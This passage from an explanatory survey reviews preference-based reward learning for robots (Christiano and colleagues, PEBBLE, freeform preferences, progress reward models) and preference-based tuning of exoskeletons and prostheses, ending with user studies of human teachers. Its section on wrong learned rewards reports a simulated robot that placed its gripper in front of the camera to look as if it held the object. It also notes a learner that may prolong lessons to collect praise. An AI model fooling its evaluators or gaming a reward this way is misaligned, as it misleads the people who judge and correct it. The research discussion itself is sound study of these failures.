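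Policies trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Labels from people, mostly contractors, were usually between half as useful and just as useful as those from a scripted teacher. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human labels each. People took three to five seconds per answer, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. Each result with human labels came from a single training run.

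The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 labels, which the researchers themselves gave in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than most people would want to run on a real robot. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

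The person has to keep answering as the policy improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, a Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward network had learned only from early, clumsy play and captured only part of what the game rewards.

### Making each label go further

At the start of training, a robot moves at random, so a person has to choose between two clips of aimless twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the robot explore by itself before asking anything. During this phase, it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

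exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state visited so far)

The robot therefore has a variety of movements to show by the time it asks its first question.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Reinforcement learning programs can store past actions and learn from them again, but the stored rewards go out of date when new labels change the reward network. PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards after each update, so a new label changes what the robot learns from everything it has done. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and having the robot explore first improved it further.

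With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks, while a version of Christiano and colleagues' method with the same number of labels did not. The PEBBLE researchers also taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 labels of their own, compared with the earlier 900. This is only a rough measure of the reduction in labels, because the teachers in both cases were experts who had designed the method, and nobody scored the flips.

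Learning to handle objects takes many more labels. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note that PEBBLE needed 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer. A person giving one label every four seconds would need about 28 hours.

Their solution is to pretrain the reward network on other tasks, since a network that has learned about opening windows should need less help with doors. They use a technique called meta-learning to find starting weights ψ for the network that minimise

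Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ), summed over the earlier tasks i

where Dᵢ contains the comparisons for task i, L is the cross-entropy and α is the size of an adjustment. The expression measures the network's error after one adjustment to each task, so the training favours weights that adapt quickly. On a new task, the program returns to these weights whenever labels arrive and adapts them again to all the labels so far.

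After pretraining on 10 tasks, the method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new simulated tasks, using a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE. That figure excludes the pretraining labels, which Hejna and Sadigh generated from the known rewards of the earlier tasks. They expect training from scratch to work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

Real people found many of the questions too hard because the two clips often looked identical. Clips on which the reward networks disagree may differ only slightly in the angle of a joint. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and showed them more pairs chosen at random. With these changes, people could teach simulated robots to close a window, which they could not do with PEBBLE.

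The researchers then tested the method on a real arm, which had to reach a point or push a block to one. In the reaching task, the arm ended 5.6 and 6.1 cm from the two targets, compared with 12.9 and 10.5 cm with PEBBLE. But the labels were artificial and the policies had learned in simulation, so the experiment tested transfer to a real robot without testing how well people could teach one.

### Combining comparisons with other input

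A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, while even a clumsy demonstration shows roughly what the task is. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts with demonstrations and uses comparisons to refine the result. The reward is again a weighted sum of known features, and the method keeps a probability for each possible θ. The demonstrations set the initial probabilities, with a low β because people demonstrate imprecisely, and the answer to each comparison then updates those probabilities.

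They also prove that asking for demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking for them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one.

The best question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. Bıyık and colleagues measure this as

information = H(answer) − average H(answer | θ)

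where H is entropy, measured in bits. Suppose a robot considers two values of θ equally likely. If a person with the first θ would pick clip A 95% of the time and a person with the second would pick it 5% of the time, the answer is worth 0.71 bits. If the figures are 52% and 48%, it is worth only 0.001 bits, even though the robot is just as unsure what the person will say. The robot stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than the cost of the person's time.

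In simulation, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations did not always help. On a simulated arm that was hard to steer, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, because poor demonstrations made it more confident in the wrong weights.

Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They gave either five demonstrations, or one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after comparisons and preferred that way of teaching (both p < 0.05), but did not find it significantly easier. Each comparison question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one participant found the questions tricky to understand. The study used an older method of choosing questions, which ignores how hard they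 are to answer.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* removes the need for known features. Mehta and Losey's program makes altered copies of the movements a person shows and trains a neural network to score the originals higher. It thus treats demonstrations, corrections and rankings all as comparisons between trajectories. The robot then computes a high-scoring trajectory instead of learning a policy by trial and error, so teaching and learning together took about 10 minutes.

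Fifteen people tried this on a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup low, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The robot had significantly lower regret than both a robot trained by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and one that combined demonstrations with comparisons, as in the Atari experiments. It beat behaviour cloning significantly only on the task of keeping away from the person. Participants rated it the best learner, but their preference for it over behaviour cloning was not significant.

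In simulations with six inputs, using all three kinds of input produced lower regret than using any one or two. The saving here comes partly from the simplicity of the tasks. A robot can compute a trajectory for carrying a cup to a known goal, but this would be much harder for folding clothes, where it has to react to how the cloth moves.

### When the learned reward is wrong

Evaluators can judge a robot's behavior only from what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera. It seemed to be holding the object, so the evaluators approved. More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

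A reward network can also learn the wrong reward even when every label is correct. For example, a person might compare 100 pairs of clips of a feeding robot and always prefer the clip in which the food reaches the mouth. If the arm also moves more slowly in the preferred clip in 95 of the pairs, a network that scores only slowness will predict 95% of the answers. A policy trained on that reward may hold the spoon still.

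*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this dependence on accidental patterns "reward confusion". The paper compares it to a known failure in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so a program may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined the problem systematically on three benchmark tasks. The learned rewards did not depend on what made the behaviour good, and policies trained on them failed to behave as intended. Noise and bias in the labels affected the results, as did the choice of information given to the network. Bobu and colleagues' feature networks similarly picked up accidental correlations when they received both positions and orientations.

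Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor test of a reward if those comparisons contain the same coincidence. A better test is to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does in a changed scene. When Bıyık and colleagues did this with their real arm, some rewards learned from five demonstrations put so much weight on avoiding the block that the arm did not try to reach the goal. Rewards learned with comparisons had this problem much less.

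### Does the robot need a reward at all?

Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without first learning a reward that could be wrong. In noisily rational behaviour, the less likely an action is, the further it falls short of the best one, so the logarithm of an action's probability under the policy can serve as its score. Javdani and colleagues also used this property of noisily rational behaviour to interpret joystick inputs.

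For example, suppose each clip contains two actions. The current policy would take the actions in the first clip with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and those in the second with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying within each clip gives 0.25 and 0.125, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125), or 67%. If the person prefers it, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in the second clip, without using a reward network or reinforcement learning.

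This method also differs in assuming that people judge how good the robot's choices were rather than how much reward it collected. They could therefore prefer a robot that starts on its back and gets up efficiently to one that starts on its feet and stumbles. This assumption seems plausible for short clips, which often begin in different situations.

The main argument for a separate reward is that it can score behaviour nobody has labelled. Christiano and colleagues' labels covered less than 1% of their robots' experience, and the reward network scored the rest. PEBBLE's relabelling and Hejna and Sadigh's pretraining also need a reward network. Hejna and Sadigh add that adapting a reward is an ordinary prediction problem, while adapting a policy to a new task by reinforcement learning is much harder to do reliably. Contrastive learning avoids that difficulty, but only by learning from the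 clips it has.

The choice may therefore depend on whether the recordings already contain good behaviour. If they do, training directly on comparisons is simpler and leaves no reward network for the policy to exploit. Otherwise, as with a Hopper that has never done a flip, the robot has to discover the behaviour and needs something, such as a reward network, to score its new attempts.

### Large pretrained policies and general reward models

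Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* explains that adapting such a model to a new task usually takes hundreds of expert demonstrations. Comparisons are easier for ordinary users to give, but a robot may need very many.

A vision-language model can make the comparisons instead of people, as in the 2024 method RL-VLM-F. GRAPE, also from 2024, uses preferences to tune a vision-language-action model. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAPE as asking a model about specific steps of a task to get more detailed feedback. Getting feedback from a model saves human labour, but a model that sees only the camera image could be fooled in the same way as the people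 who watched the gripper. Bıyık also notes that such models learned mainly from videos of people and have to generalise to robots.

Other researchers train reward models for robots in general. ReWiND, developed by Bıyık and colleagues, uses a video and a written instruction to predict what fraction of a task a robot has completed. It learns from successful demonstrations, so the researchers create failures by playing parts of the videos backwards. In a six-frame video of an arm reaching for a cup, the first four frames have progress values of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6. Repeating the third and second frames after the fourth makes the arm seem to retreat, so the values fall to 3/6 and then 2/6. If the instruction does not match the video, progress is zero.

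A robot can then practise a new task from its description alone, using predicted progress as the reward. In simulation, when data were scarce, policies trained this way succeeded much more often on unfamiliar tasks than those trained with earlier reward models.

The July 2026 survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* explains that such rewards are useful because a signal that arrives only at the end does not show whether the robot was making progress, standing still or undoing its work. But it also finds that the methods differ so much in inputs, outputs and tests that it is hard to compare them or tell what their results establish.

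Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a related signal for its 2025 model π*0.6. The model learns from its own attempts and from interventions in which a person takes over. A second network, trained on successes and failures, predicts how much longer the task will take, and the policy learns which actions did better than predicted. Bıyık points out that many earlier methods gave every intervention the same penalty, which discards information about what the person was trying to correct.

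Progress is different from preference, however. If a robot puts a coffee cup on the table, a progress model may give it the full score whether the cup travelled high or low. Torne and colleagues likewise criticize several reward models from 2026, including Robometer and RoboReward, for measuring how far the task has progressed and ignoring how the robot did it.

### Comparisons explained in words

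People can find it hard to judge which of two attempts is better overall. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt the robot might use its gripper, which is unhygienic, while in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. A person who has to pick one attempt cannot say that each was better in a different way.

People can also comment on a single attempt instead of comparing two. Bıyık describes a method that learns from remarks such as a request to cut a dessert into larger slices. The method was almost twice as fast as learning from pairs, because people watched one trajectory instead of two. It can also learn from what people choose to mention, since someone who comments on the size of the slices but not the syrup probably cares more about the size.

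Freeform preference learning also uses pairs, but people judge each pair separately on each quality, such as speed, hygiene or care. Torne and colleagues built the reward network from a vision-language model, and it takes the name of the quality as part of its input. It can therefore treat "fast" and "speed" as similar without the designer defining a fixed list of qualities. The network learns from each judgement through the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score per quality.

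The robot then learns to imitate all its recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores included in the instruction. An attempt might score 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene. To get good performance, the user asks for high scores in the instruction. This method keeps an explicit reward but replaces trial-and-error optimisation with imitation. The researchers then collect and label new attempts and repeat the cycle.

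Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with human labels, comparing between 239 and 325 pairs of attempts per task. The table shows the percentage success rates, based on 20 attempts per task for each method:

| Training method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Copy demonstrations and successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
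| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Freeform preferences | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

For the "more pairs" row, the researchers collected between 800 and 1,625 overall comparisons per task, roughly matching the number of separate judgements for most tasks. The advantage therefore came mainly from what people judged rather than how many labels they gave. Each separate judgement also took only a little over half as long to collect as an overall comparison, because people could make several judgements about each pair of videos they watched.

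The cube task somewhat inflates the freeform method's average. The robot had to put the cube in whichever of three bowls the user chose, and only the freeform method could change its target to match. Without that task, the freeform method's lead over the next best method falls from 38 percentage points to 33. The researchers also fixed the list of qualities in advance for three of the four tasks. People named their own qualities only in the toast task, where they came up with 41 different labels.

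In simulation, Torne and colleagues also compared ways of using the reward. On a task of putting two objects away in order, the freeform method succeeded 84% of the time. When they averaged the same kind of scores into one number and used that number to decide which attempts to imitate most strongly, success fell to 18%. Their version of Physical Intelligence's approach reached 17%, although it had few successes to learn from and was not the company's own system. In a second simulated task, the robot learned to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg after seeing quick placements only on the left.

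Separate scores could also help a robot adapt to personal taste. One of the qualities for setting the table was formality, with the small plate on the left in the most formal arrangement and on the right in the least formal. Someone who prefers an informal table could in principle ask for a low formality score without retraining the robot. But the experiments measured success at goals the researchers had chosen, and did not test whether people were happier with their own settings. Nor did the two 15-person studies on real arms, in which the experimenters told participants what to teach. A user who cares about a quality outside the policy's fixed list would still need the policy to be retrained.

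## Fitting exoskeletons and prostheses to their wearers

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears over their limbs, and a prosthesis replaces a missing limb. Wearers feel a change in either device's settings within a few steps, so they can compare two settings quickly. But they have to walk to test each setting, which rules out methods that need hundreds of answers.

Most walking exoskeletons add torque, or turning force, at the hip or ankle. Their settings determine when in each stride the torque peaks, how strong it is and how quickly it builds. If the exoskeleton does all the walking, the settings include the length, width and duration of each step. A prosthetic ankle has a stiffness, the torque with which it resists each degree of bending.

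Small changes in timing can determine whether a device helps at all. *A Simple Exoskeleton That Assists Plantarflexion Can Reduce the Metabolic Cost* (Malcolm, Derave and colleagues, 2013) describes how people walking in earlier ankle exoskeletons used at least as much energy as they did without one. The new device reduced energy use by 6%, provided that it started to push just before the opposite heel landed.

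The best setting also varies between people. Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017) warn in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters* that settings that help one person may hinder another. A fitting chart based on body size might not solve this. Michigan Robotics' *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* reports that height and weight had no effect on the settings people preferred in a study of ankle exoskeletons by Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022).

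### Tuning by the energy the body spends

In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a program changes the settings while a person uses the device, measures how the person responds and uses the result to choose the next settings. The usual measure is metabolic cost, the energy the body spends, which researchers calculate from the wearer's breath:

power per kilogram = (0.278 × oxygen used + 0.075 × carbon dioxide produced) / body mass

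with both gases in millilitres per minute. A 70 kg person who uses 1,000 ml of oxygen and produces 850 ml of carbon dioxide each minute is spending about 4.9 watts per kilogram.

Zhang and colleagues (2017) tuned four settings in this way, as described in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their program used an evolution strategy, which tested a batch of settings, ranked them by how much energy the wearer used and drew the next batch from around the best ones. This kind of optimisation has improved the performance of the same laboratory hardware fourfold. However, some of that gain comes from finding settings that suit nearly everyone, and some from wearers learning to use the device.

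Breath is a slow and noisy signal of energy cost because the body takes minutes to settle into a new level of effort and measurements vary from breath to breath. Liu and colleagues measured energy cost by having people walk for five minutes and averaging the last three. Testing 30 settings this way would take two and a half hours of walking.

A program can save time by predicting where the measurement will settle. Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, used a first-order model, which assumes that measured energy use approaches its final level exponentially. If the time constant is 40 seconds, for example, the measurement completes 95% of the change in two minutes, and the model can estimate the rest. Tuning two settings this way still took about four times as long as the 11 minutes people needed in a later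 study to tune four settings by feel.

Energy use also leaves out pain, comfort, stability and satisfaction, as Michigan Robotics points out. It provides almost no information about exoskeletons that do the walking themselves, because the wearer doesn't have to make an effort.

### Learning from "this one felt better"

A wearer's preference can take all these things into account, but the program has to infer it from a handful of comparisons. One way is to model the wearer's satisfaction with a Gaussian process, which gives every setting an estimated value and an uncertainty. The process assumes that similar settings feel similar. A common formula for how closely the values of settings x and x′ are linked is

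correlation = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ determines how far the similarity extends. If the setting is step length and ℓ is 3 cm, then steps of 15 and 18 cm have a correlation of 0.61, while steps of 8 and 18 cm have almost none.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used this model in an algorithm called COSPAR. They assume that the wearer's impression of each setting is its true value f plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the wearer prefers A to B is then

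P(A over B) = F((f(A) − f(B)) / √2σ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. This is similar to the Bradley-Terry formula, with more noise corresponding to a lower β.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, σ is also 1, and the wearer prefers 18 cm steps to 8 cm steps. The estimate for 18 cm rises to about 0.4, and the estimate for 8 cm falls to about −0.4. The estimate for 15 cm rises to about 0.2, although the wearer has never tried it. The method needs so few tests because each comparison also updates the estimates for untried step lengths. Unlike a weighted sum of features, the model can represent a wearer who likes medium steps and dislikes both extremes.

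The program then has to choose the next setting to test. Always picking the one with the highest estimate would be comfortable but could miss something better, while always picking the most uncertain one would make the wearer walk with many bad settings. COSPAR draws a random curve from those plausible given the answers so far, and tests the setting where that curve peaks. It therefore rarely tests settings the wearer clearly dislikes, but sometimes tries untested ones that the answers haven't ruled out.

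### COSPAR and LINECOSPAR

Tucker and colleagues tested COSPAR on Atalante, an exoskeleton that has 12 powered joints and can walk without crutches. The company Wandercraft developed it for people with impaired mobility. The researchers computed a library of stable gaits in advance, so the wearer's preferences could only lead to gaits that the machine could walk safely.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. They decided when to end each trial, then compared the gait only with the previous one, because people had difficulty remembering more than two. They could also suggest a longer or shorter step, as in coactive learning. COSPAR records a suggestion as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried. It can give the suggestion less weight than a real comparison because the person has not felt the suggested gait. In simulations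 with 100 artificial preference functions, suggestions always sped up learning.

After the 20 trials, each person walked with the gaits that COSPAR rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the gaits in the same order as the program. The chance of this happening with random rankings is 1 in 216, but the program chose gaits that it predicted would feel very different, which made the test easier. One person also repeated the procedure with two settings at a time, and the rankings matched again.

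COSPAR becomes too slow with more settings, because it keeps an estimate for every combination. Ten values for each of six settings make a million combinations. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, therefore developed LINECOSPAR, which searches along one line at a time. Each round has four steps:

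1. The program draws a line in a random direction through the setting it currently thinks is best.
2. It updates its estimates only for points along the line and for settings that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
3. It draws a random plausible curve over these points and tests the setting where the curve peaks.
4. The wearer compares the new gait with the previous one and can suggest a change.

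With ten points on the line, the program has at most 68 combinations of settings to consider in the 30th round, however many dimensions there are. A line in a random direction usually changes all the settings together, so the search can exploit links between them, such as a preference for short steps that are also quick.

Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton used LINECOSPAR to tune six settings, including step length and the tilt of the pelvis. They tried 30 gaits in about an hour. The researchers then had each person compare the gait the program predicted they would like best with four random ones, without telling them that this validation phase had begun. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, and a fifth preferred it three times out of four. The sixth preferred it only once, so the search seems to have failed for that person.

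The preferred step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the whole range available. Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict everyone's choices. Most people's choices fitted measures that favour dynamic walking, in which the body moves ahead of the point supporting it, as in ordinary walking. One person preferred gaits that kept their weight more nearly over the supporting foot. A formula fitted to the other five people predicted only 12.5% of this person's choices, well below the 50% expected by chance. An exoskeleton using the group's formula would therefore have given this person almost the opposite of what they wanted.

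### Can people find their own best setting?

Wearers could also adjust the controls directly, without an algorithm. In Ingraham, Remy and Rouse's study, people used a touch screen to adjust the timing and strength of an ankle exoskeleton's push while they walked. The screen did not show the settings, so they had to rely on how the push felt. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* that these participants reliably found their preferred assistance again. The participants tested an average of 25.6 settings in the first block of trials, for roughly five seconds each.

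Their choices later helped to train a program that suggests settings. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (Lee, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network to rank possible settings, much like the reward networks that score robot behaviour. According to Michigan Robotics' *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, an evolutionary algorithm varies settings that earlier users liked, and the network, trained on those users' choices, ranks the results. The wearer compares the top suggestion with their previous choice, and the answer shapes the next set of variations.

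Liu and colleagues avoided the need for earlier users' data by returning to a Gaussian process. Their program chooses settings with the highest value of

estimate + √β × uncertainty

where β here sets how much the program explores, and has nothing to do with rationality. If one setting has an estimate of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 0.3 and 0.4, the program tries the second when √β is 1.58 but the first when it is 0.5. To save time, the program draws 90% of its candidates from around settings that the wearer seems to like and the rest at random.

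The table compares how often people preferred the setting that each method had found to a random one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Type of exoskeleton | Settings tuned | People | Length of search | Preferred to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINECOSPAR | Full legs | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | 83% |
| Lee and colleagues | Ankle | 4 | 13 | Under 50 comparisons | 88% |
| Liu and colleagues | Hip | 6 | 5 | 20 comparisons | 91% |

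The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the devices and the ranges of random settings differed. Beating a random setting is also a weak test. Liu and colleagues found that people chose the learned setting less often when the random one produced a similar torque pattern. The results are therefore good evidence that the methods find the right region of settings, but not that they find the best setting within it.

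*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) used a harder test. Eight healthy people compared 12 pairs of torque patterns, walking for 20 seconds with each. The researchers then tested each person's preferred pattern against versions with the strength changed by 2 newton-metres or the timing by 7% of a stride. Most people consistently chose the original, but four of the eight did not when the change was in how quickly the torque built up. The researchers suggest that people are less sensitive to the build-up if the peak has the right strength and comes at the right moment.

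The program modelled the reward as a weighted sum of six features, which could distort the result. If such a sum increases as the hip-extension torque peaks earlier, it is always highest at the earliest peak allowed. Everyone in the study ended up with a peak near that limit, at 10.9% of the stride on average when the earliest allowed was 10%. The wearers may have wanted an even earlier peak, or a slightly later one that the formula could not identify as best.

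The preferred patterns also worked with the body's movement more than the rejected ones did. A motor's power is its torque multiplied by the speed of the joint, and is negative when the motor pushes against the movement. The preferred patterns had less negative power relative to positive power. An exoskeleton can measure this ratio without feedback from the wearer, so the ratio could help narrow the search before the first comparison.

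### Preference and energy compared

Schäfer and colleagues measured how self-tuning affects the energy people use to walk. Eleven healthy people who had never used an exoskeleton walked on a treadmill and used a thumbstick to adjust the timing of a hip exoskeleton's torque. They set when the torque switched from flexing the hip to extending it, when the extension torque peaked, when the torque switched back to flexing, and when the flexion torque peaked. The strength was fixed at 12 newton-metres, about 17% of the peak torque a hip produces when extending during walking.

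Participants took 10.9 minutes on average to find a pattern they liked. Their preferred pattern reduced energy use by 16.6% compared with wearing the exoskeleton at zero torque, with individual reductions from 12.2% to 21.6%. This comparison overstates the saving over walking without the device, because the wearer carries its weight even at zero torque. After accounting for the estimated energy needed to carry it, Schäfer and colleagues put that saving at 13.1%, in the middle of the range for hip exoskeletons.

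They then compared the preferred timings with those from studies that minimised energy use. The table gives average timings as percentages of a stride, measured from when the heel lands. The middle column combines two studies, one of extension and one of flexion, and the last column comes from a study of both together.

| Event | Preferred | Lowest energy (separate studies) | Lowest energy (joint study) |
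|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to extension | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Extension peak | 20.0 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| Switch to flexion | 44.2 | 38.7 | 32.6 |
| Flexion peak | 68.1 | 75.3 | 65.9 |

On average, people preferred the switch to flexion to come later than the energy studies recommend. Part of this difference may come from the procedure, because everyone started from the same pattern, with a late switch, and moved the switch earlier. Some people explored only part of the range, and in 97.5% of cases they changed one timing at a time. The averages also come from different people using different devices, and individual preferences differed by as much as 22.5% of a stride, so the table doesn't show how far any one person's preference was from their own energy optimum.

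To test this more directly, Schäfer and colleagues moved each preferred timing earlier and later by 4% and 8% of a stride. None of these changes significantly affected the energy saving, and in all but two cases the average saving was statistically equivalent to the original, within a margin of five percentage points. If energy use varies this little around the preferred setting, following the wearer's preference sacrifices little of the saving. But the researchers changed only one timing at a time, and changing several together might have had a larger effect.

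The participants felt less in control with assistance, even though they had chosen it. Their sense of agency, scored from 0 to 1 on a short questionnaire, was 0.80 with zero torque and 0.49 with their preferred pattern. Yang, Patel and colleagues had found that people largely keep their sense of agency over a robot they programmed themselves, but the robot in this study was moving the participants' own legs. The study did not test somebody else's settings, which might have lowered the score further.

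Liu and colleagues' energy results need more caution, because only two or three of the five participants took part in these tests and the results could easily be particular to them. They report that the preferred settings reduced metabolic energy use by 14.5% to 15.4%, depending on walking speed, compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. Compared with not wearing it, the reductions were 8.6% to 13.0%, and only 4.5% on an 800-metre outdoor route.

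Wearers' preferences can change with experience, and energy savings can grow. In Ingraham's study, preferences shifted as people got used to the exoskeleton, according to Michigan Engineering (2022). Schäfer and colleagues cite one study in which two half-hour training sessions cut energy use by a further 8.6%, and another in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before more training stopped helping. A wearer who chooses a setting in the first ten minutes will probably need to tune the device again.

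### Prostheses

Prostheses need similar tuning. A prosthetic ankle with a stiffness of 10 newton-metres per degree resists a five-degree bend with 50 newton-metres of torque. A stiffer ankle gives firmer support but makes it harder to roll forward over the foot, and wearers may want different compromises.

Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017), in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer*, designed a preference-based method for such devices. They argue that it is hard to write down an objective for a prosthesis, to model how a person will walk with it, and to run repeated experiments. Their method combines preference learning with predictive entropy search, which chooses the tests expected to reveal the most about which setting is best. COSPAR's random draws have a similar effect, but less directly.

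A system could also predict the wearer's preference. Clites and colleagues studied patients' preferences for ankle stiffness in 2021, and Ramella and colleagues describe research that used machine learning to estimate preferred stiffness from measurements of the wearer's body and movement. Good predictions would spare wearers some of the testing. But making them would still require data from other wearers, and they might fail for someone with unusual preferences, such as the LINECOSPAR participant who preferred static gaits.

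### Comfort and therapy

If somebody will wear a device all day for years, it makes sense to tune it to their preference, provided the settings are safe. In rehabilitation, though, the aim is to change how the person walks. Someone recovering from a stroke may find it most comfortable to keep their weight on the stronger leg, while a therapist wants them to use the weaker one. The patient might also prefer so much assistance that their muscles hardly work. Minimising the wearer's energy use would not solve this, since it also favours settings that spare them effort the treatment may require.

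Preference still matters in therapy, because patients may give up on a device that hurts or frightens them. The therapist could limit the range of settings and let the patient choose within it, much as Atalante's wearers chose from a library of stable gaits. As the patient improves, the therapist could move the limits to require more effort.

Liu and colleagues suggest using both patients' feedback and clinicians' evaluations as preference input. This could go wrong if the program treats them as answers from one person. When a participant had no preference, their program recorded two opposing votes, one for each setting. If a patient voted for the comfortable gait and a therapist voted for the therapeutic one, the program would receive the same data and rate the two gaits about equally. The program would need to model the two people separately, and someone would have to decide how much each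 opinion counts.

Nobody in the COSPAR, LINECOSPAR or hip-exoskeleton trials had a walking impairment. Tucker and colleagues expected people with paraplegia to have different preferences from able-bodied users, and planned to study them next. The procedure for learning preferences may also need to change, because an hour of test walking is tiring for a patient, and someone with little feeling in their legs may be unable to judge a gait by how it feels.

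## How people teach robots in user studies

Praise and scolding are harder for a robot to interpret than a comparison between two exoskeleton settings, because a person can give them at any moment and the robot has to work out what they refer to. A standard reinforcement learner treats them like any other reward, such as points in a game. This assumes that the person is scoring the learner's last action, uses a fixed standard, and would give any other learner the same score for the same action. Studies of real teachers cast doubt on all three assumptions.

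### Rewarding what should happen next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to play a game in which they taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Players used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, but could not tell Sophie what to do. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about that object.

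Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward for each action in each state. After every action, it updates the estimate:

Q ← Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best next Q − Q)

Here 0.3 is the learning rate and 0.75 is the discount on future rewards. Suppose all the estimates are zero and Sophie has just put down the spoon. The player clicks on the bowl and sends +1, hoping she will pick it up next. The formula raises the estimate for putting down the spoon to 0.3 and leaves the estimate for picking up the bowl at zero.

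Players often used rewards in this forward-looking way. For eight of them, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with these objects that deserved praise, so the reward could only be a hint to use them. In interviews, many players said they were trying to point out the next object. The game gave them no other way to direct Sophie, so although the results show that people want to guide a learner, they don't show that people would still use rewards for guidance if they could give it separately.

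The researchers therefore added a separate control for guidance. If the player right-clicked on an object before Sophie acted, she tried to choose an action that involved it. After a negative reward, she also undid her last action if she could. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) describe three changes to the standard algorithm: guidance, responsiveness to errors, and behaviour that shows the learner's state. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, an agent designed around people's teaching habits learned more quickly and effectively. That summary does not separate the benefit of guidance from the benefit of the other changes.

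Players also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie still did little right. Some told interviewers they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have felt ignored and stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. This imbalance can be a problem for a standard learner, which may get more reward by prolonging the lesson than by finishing the task.

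### Collecting praise for ever

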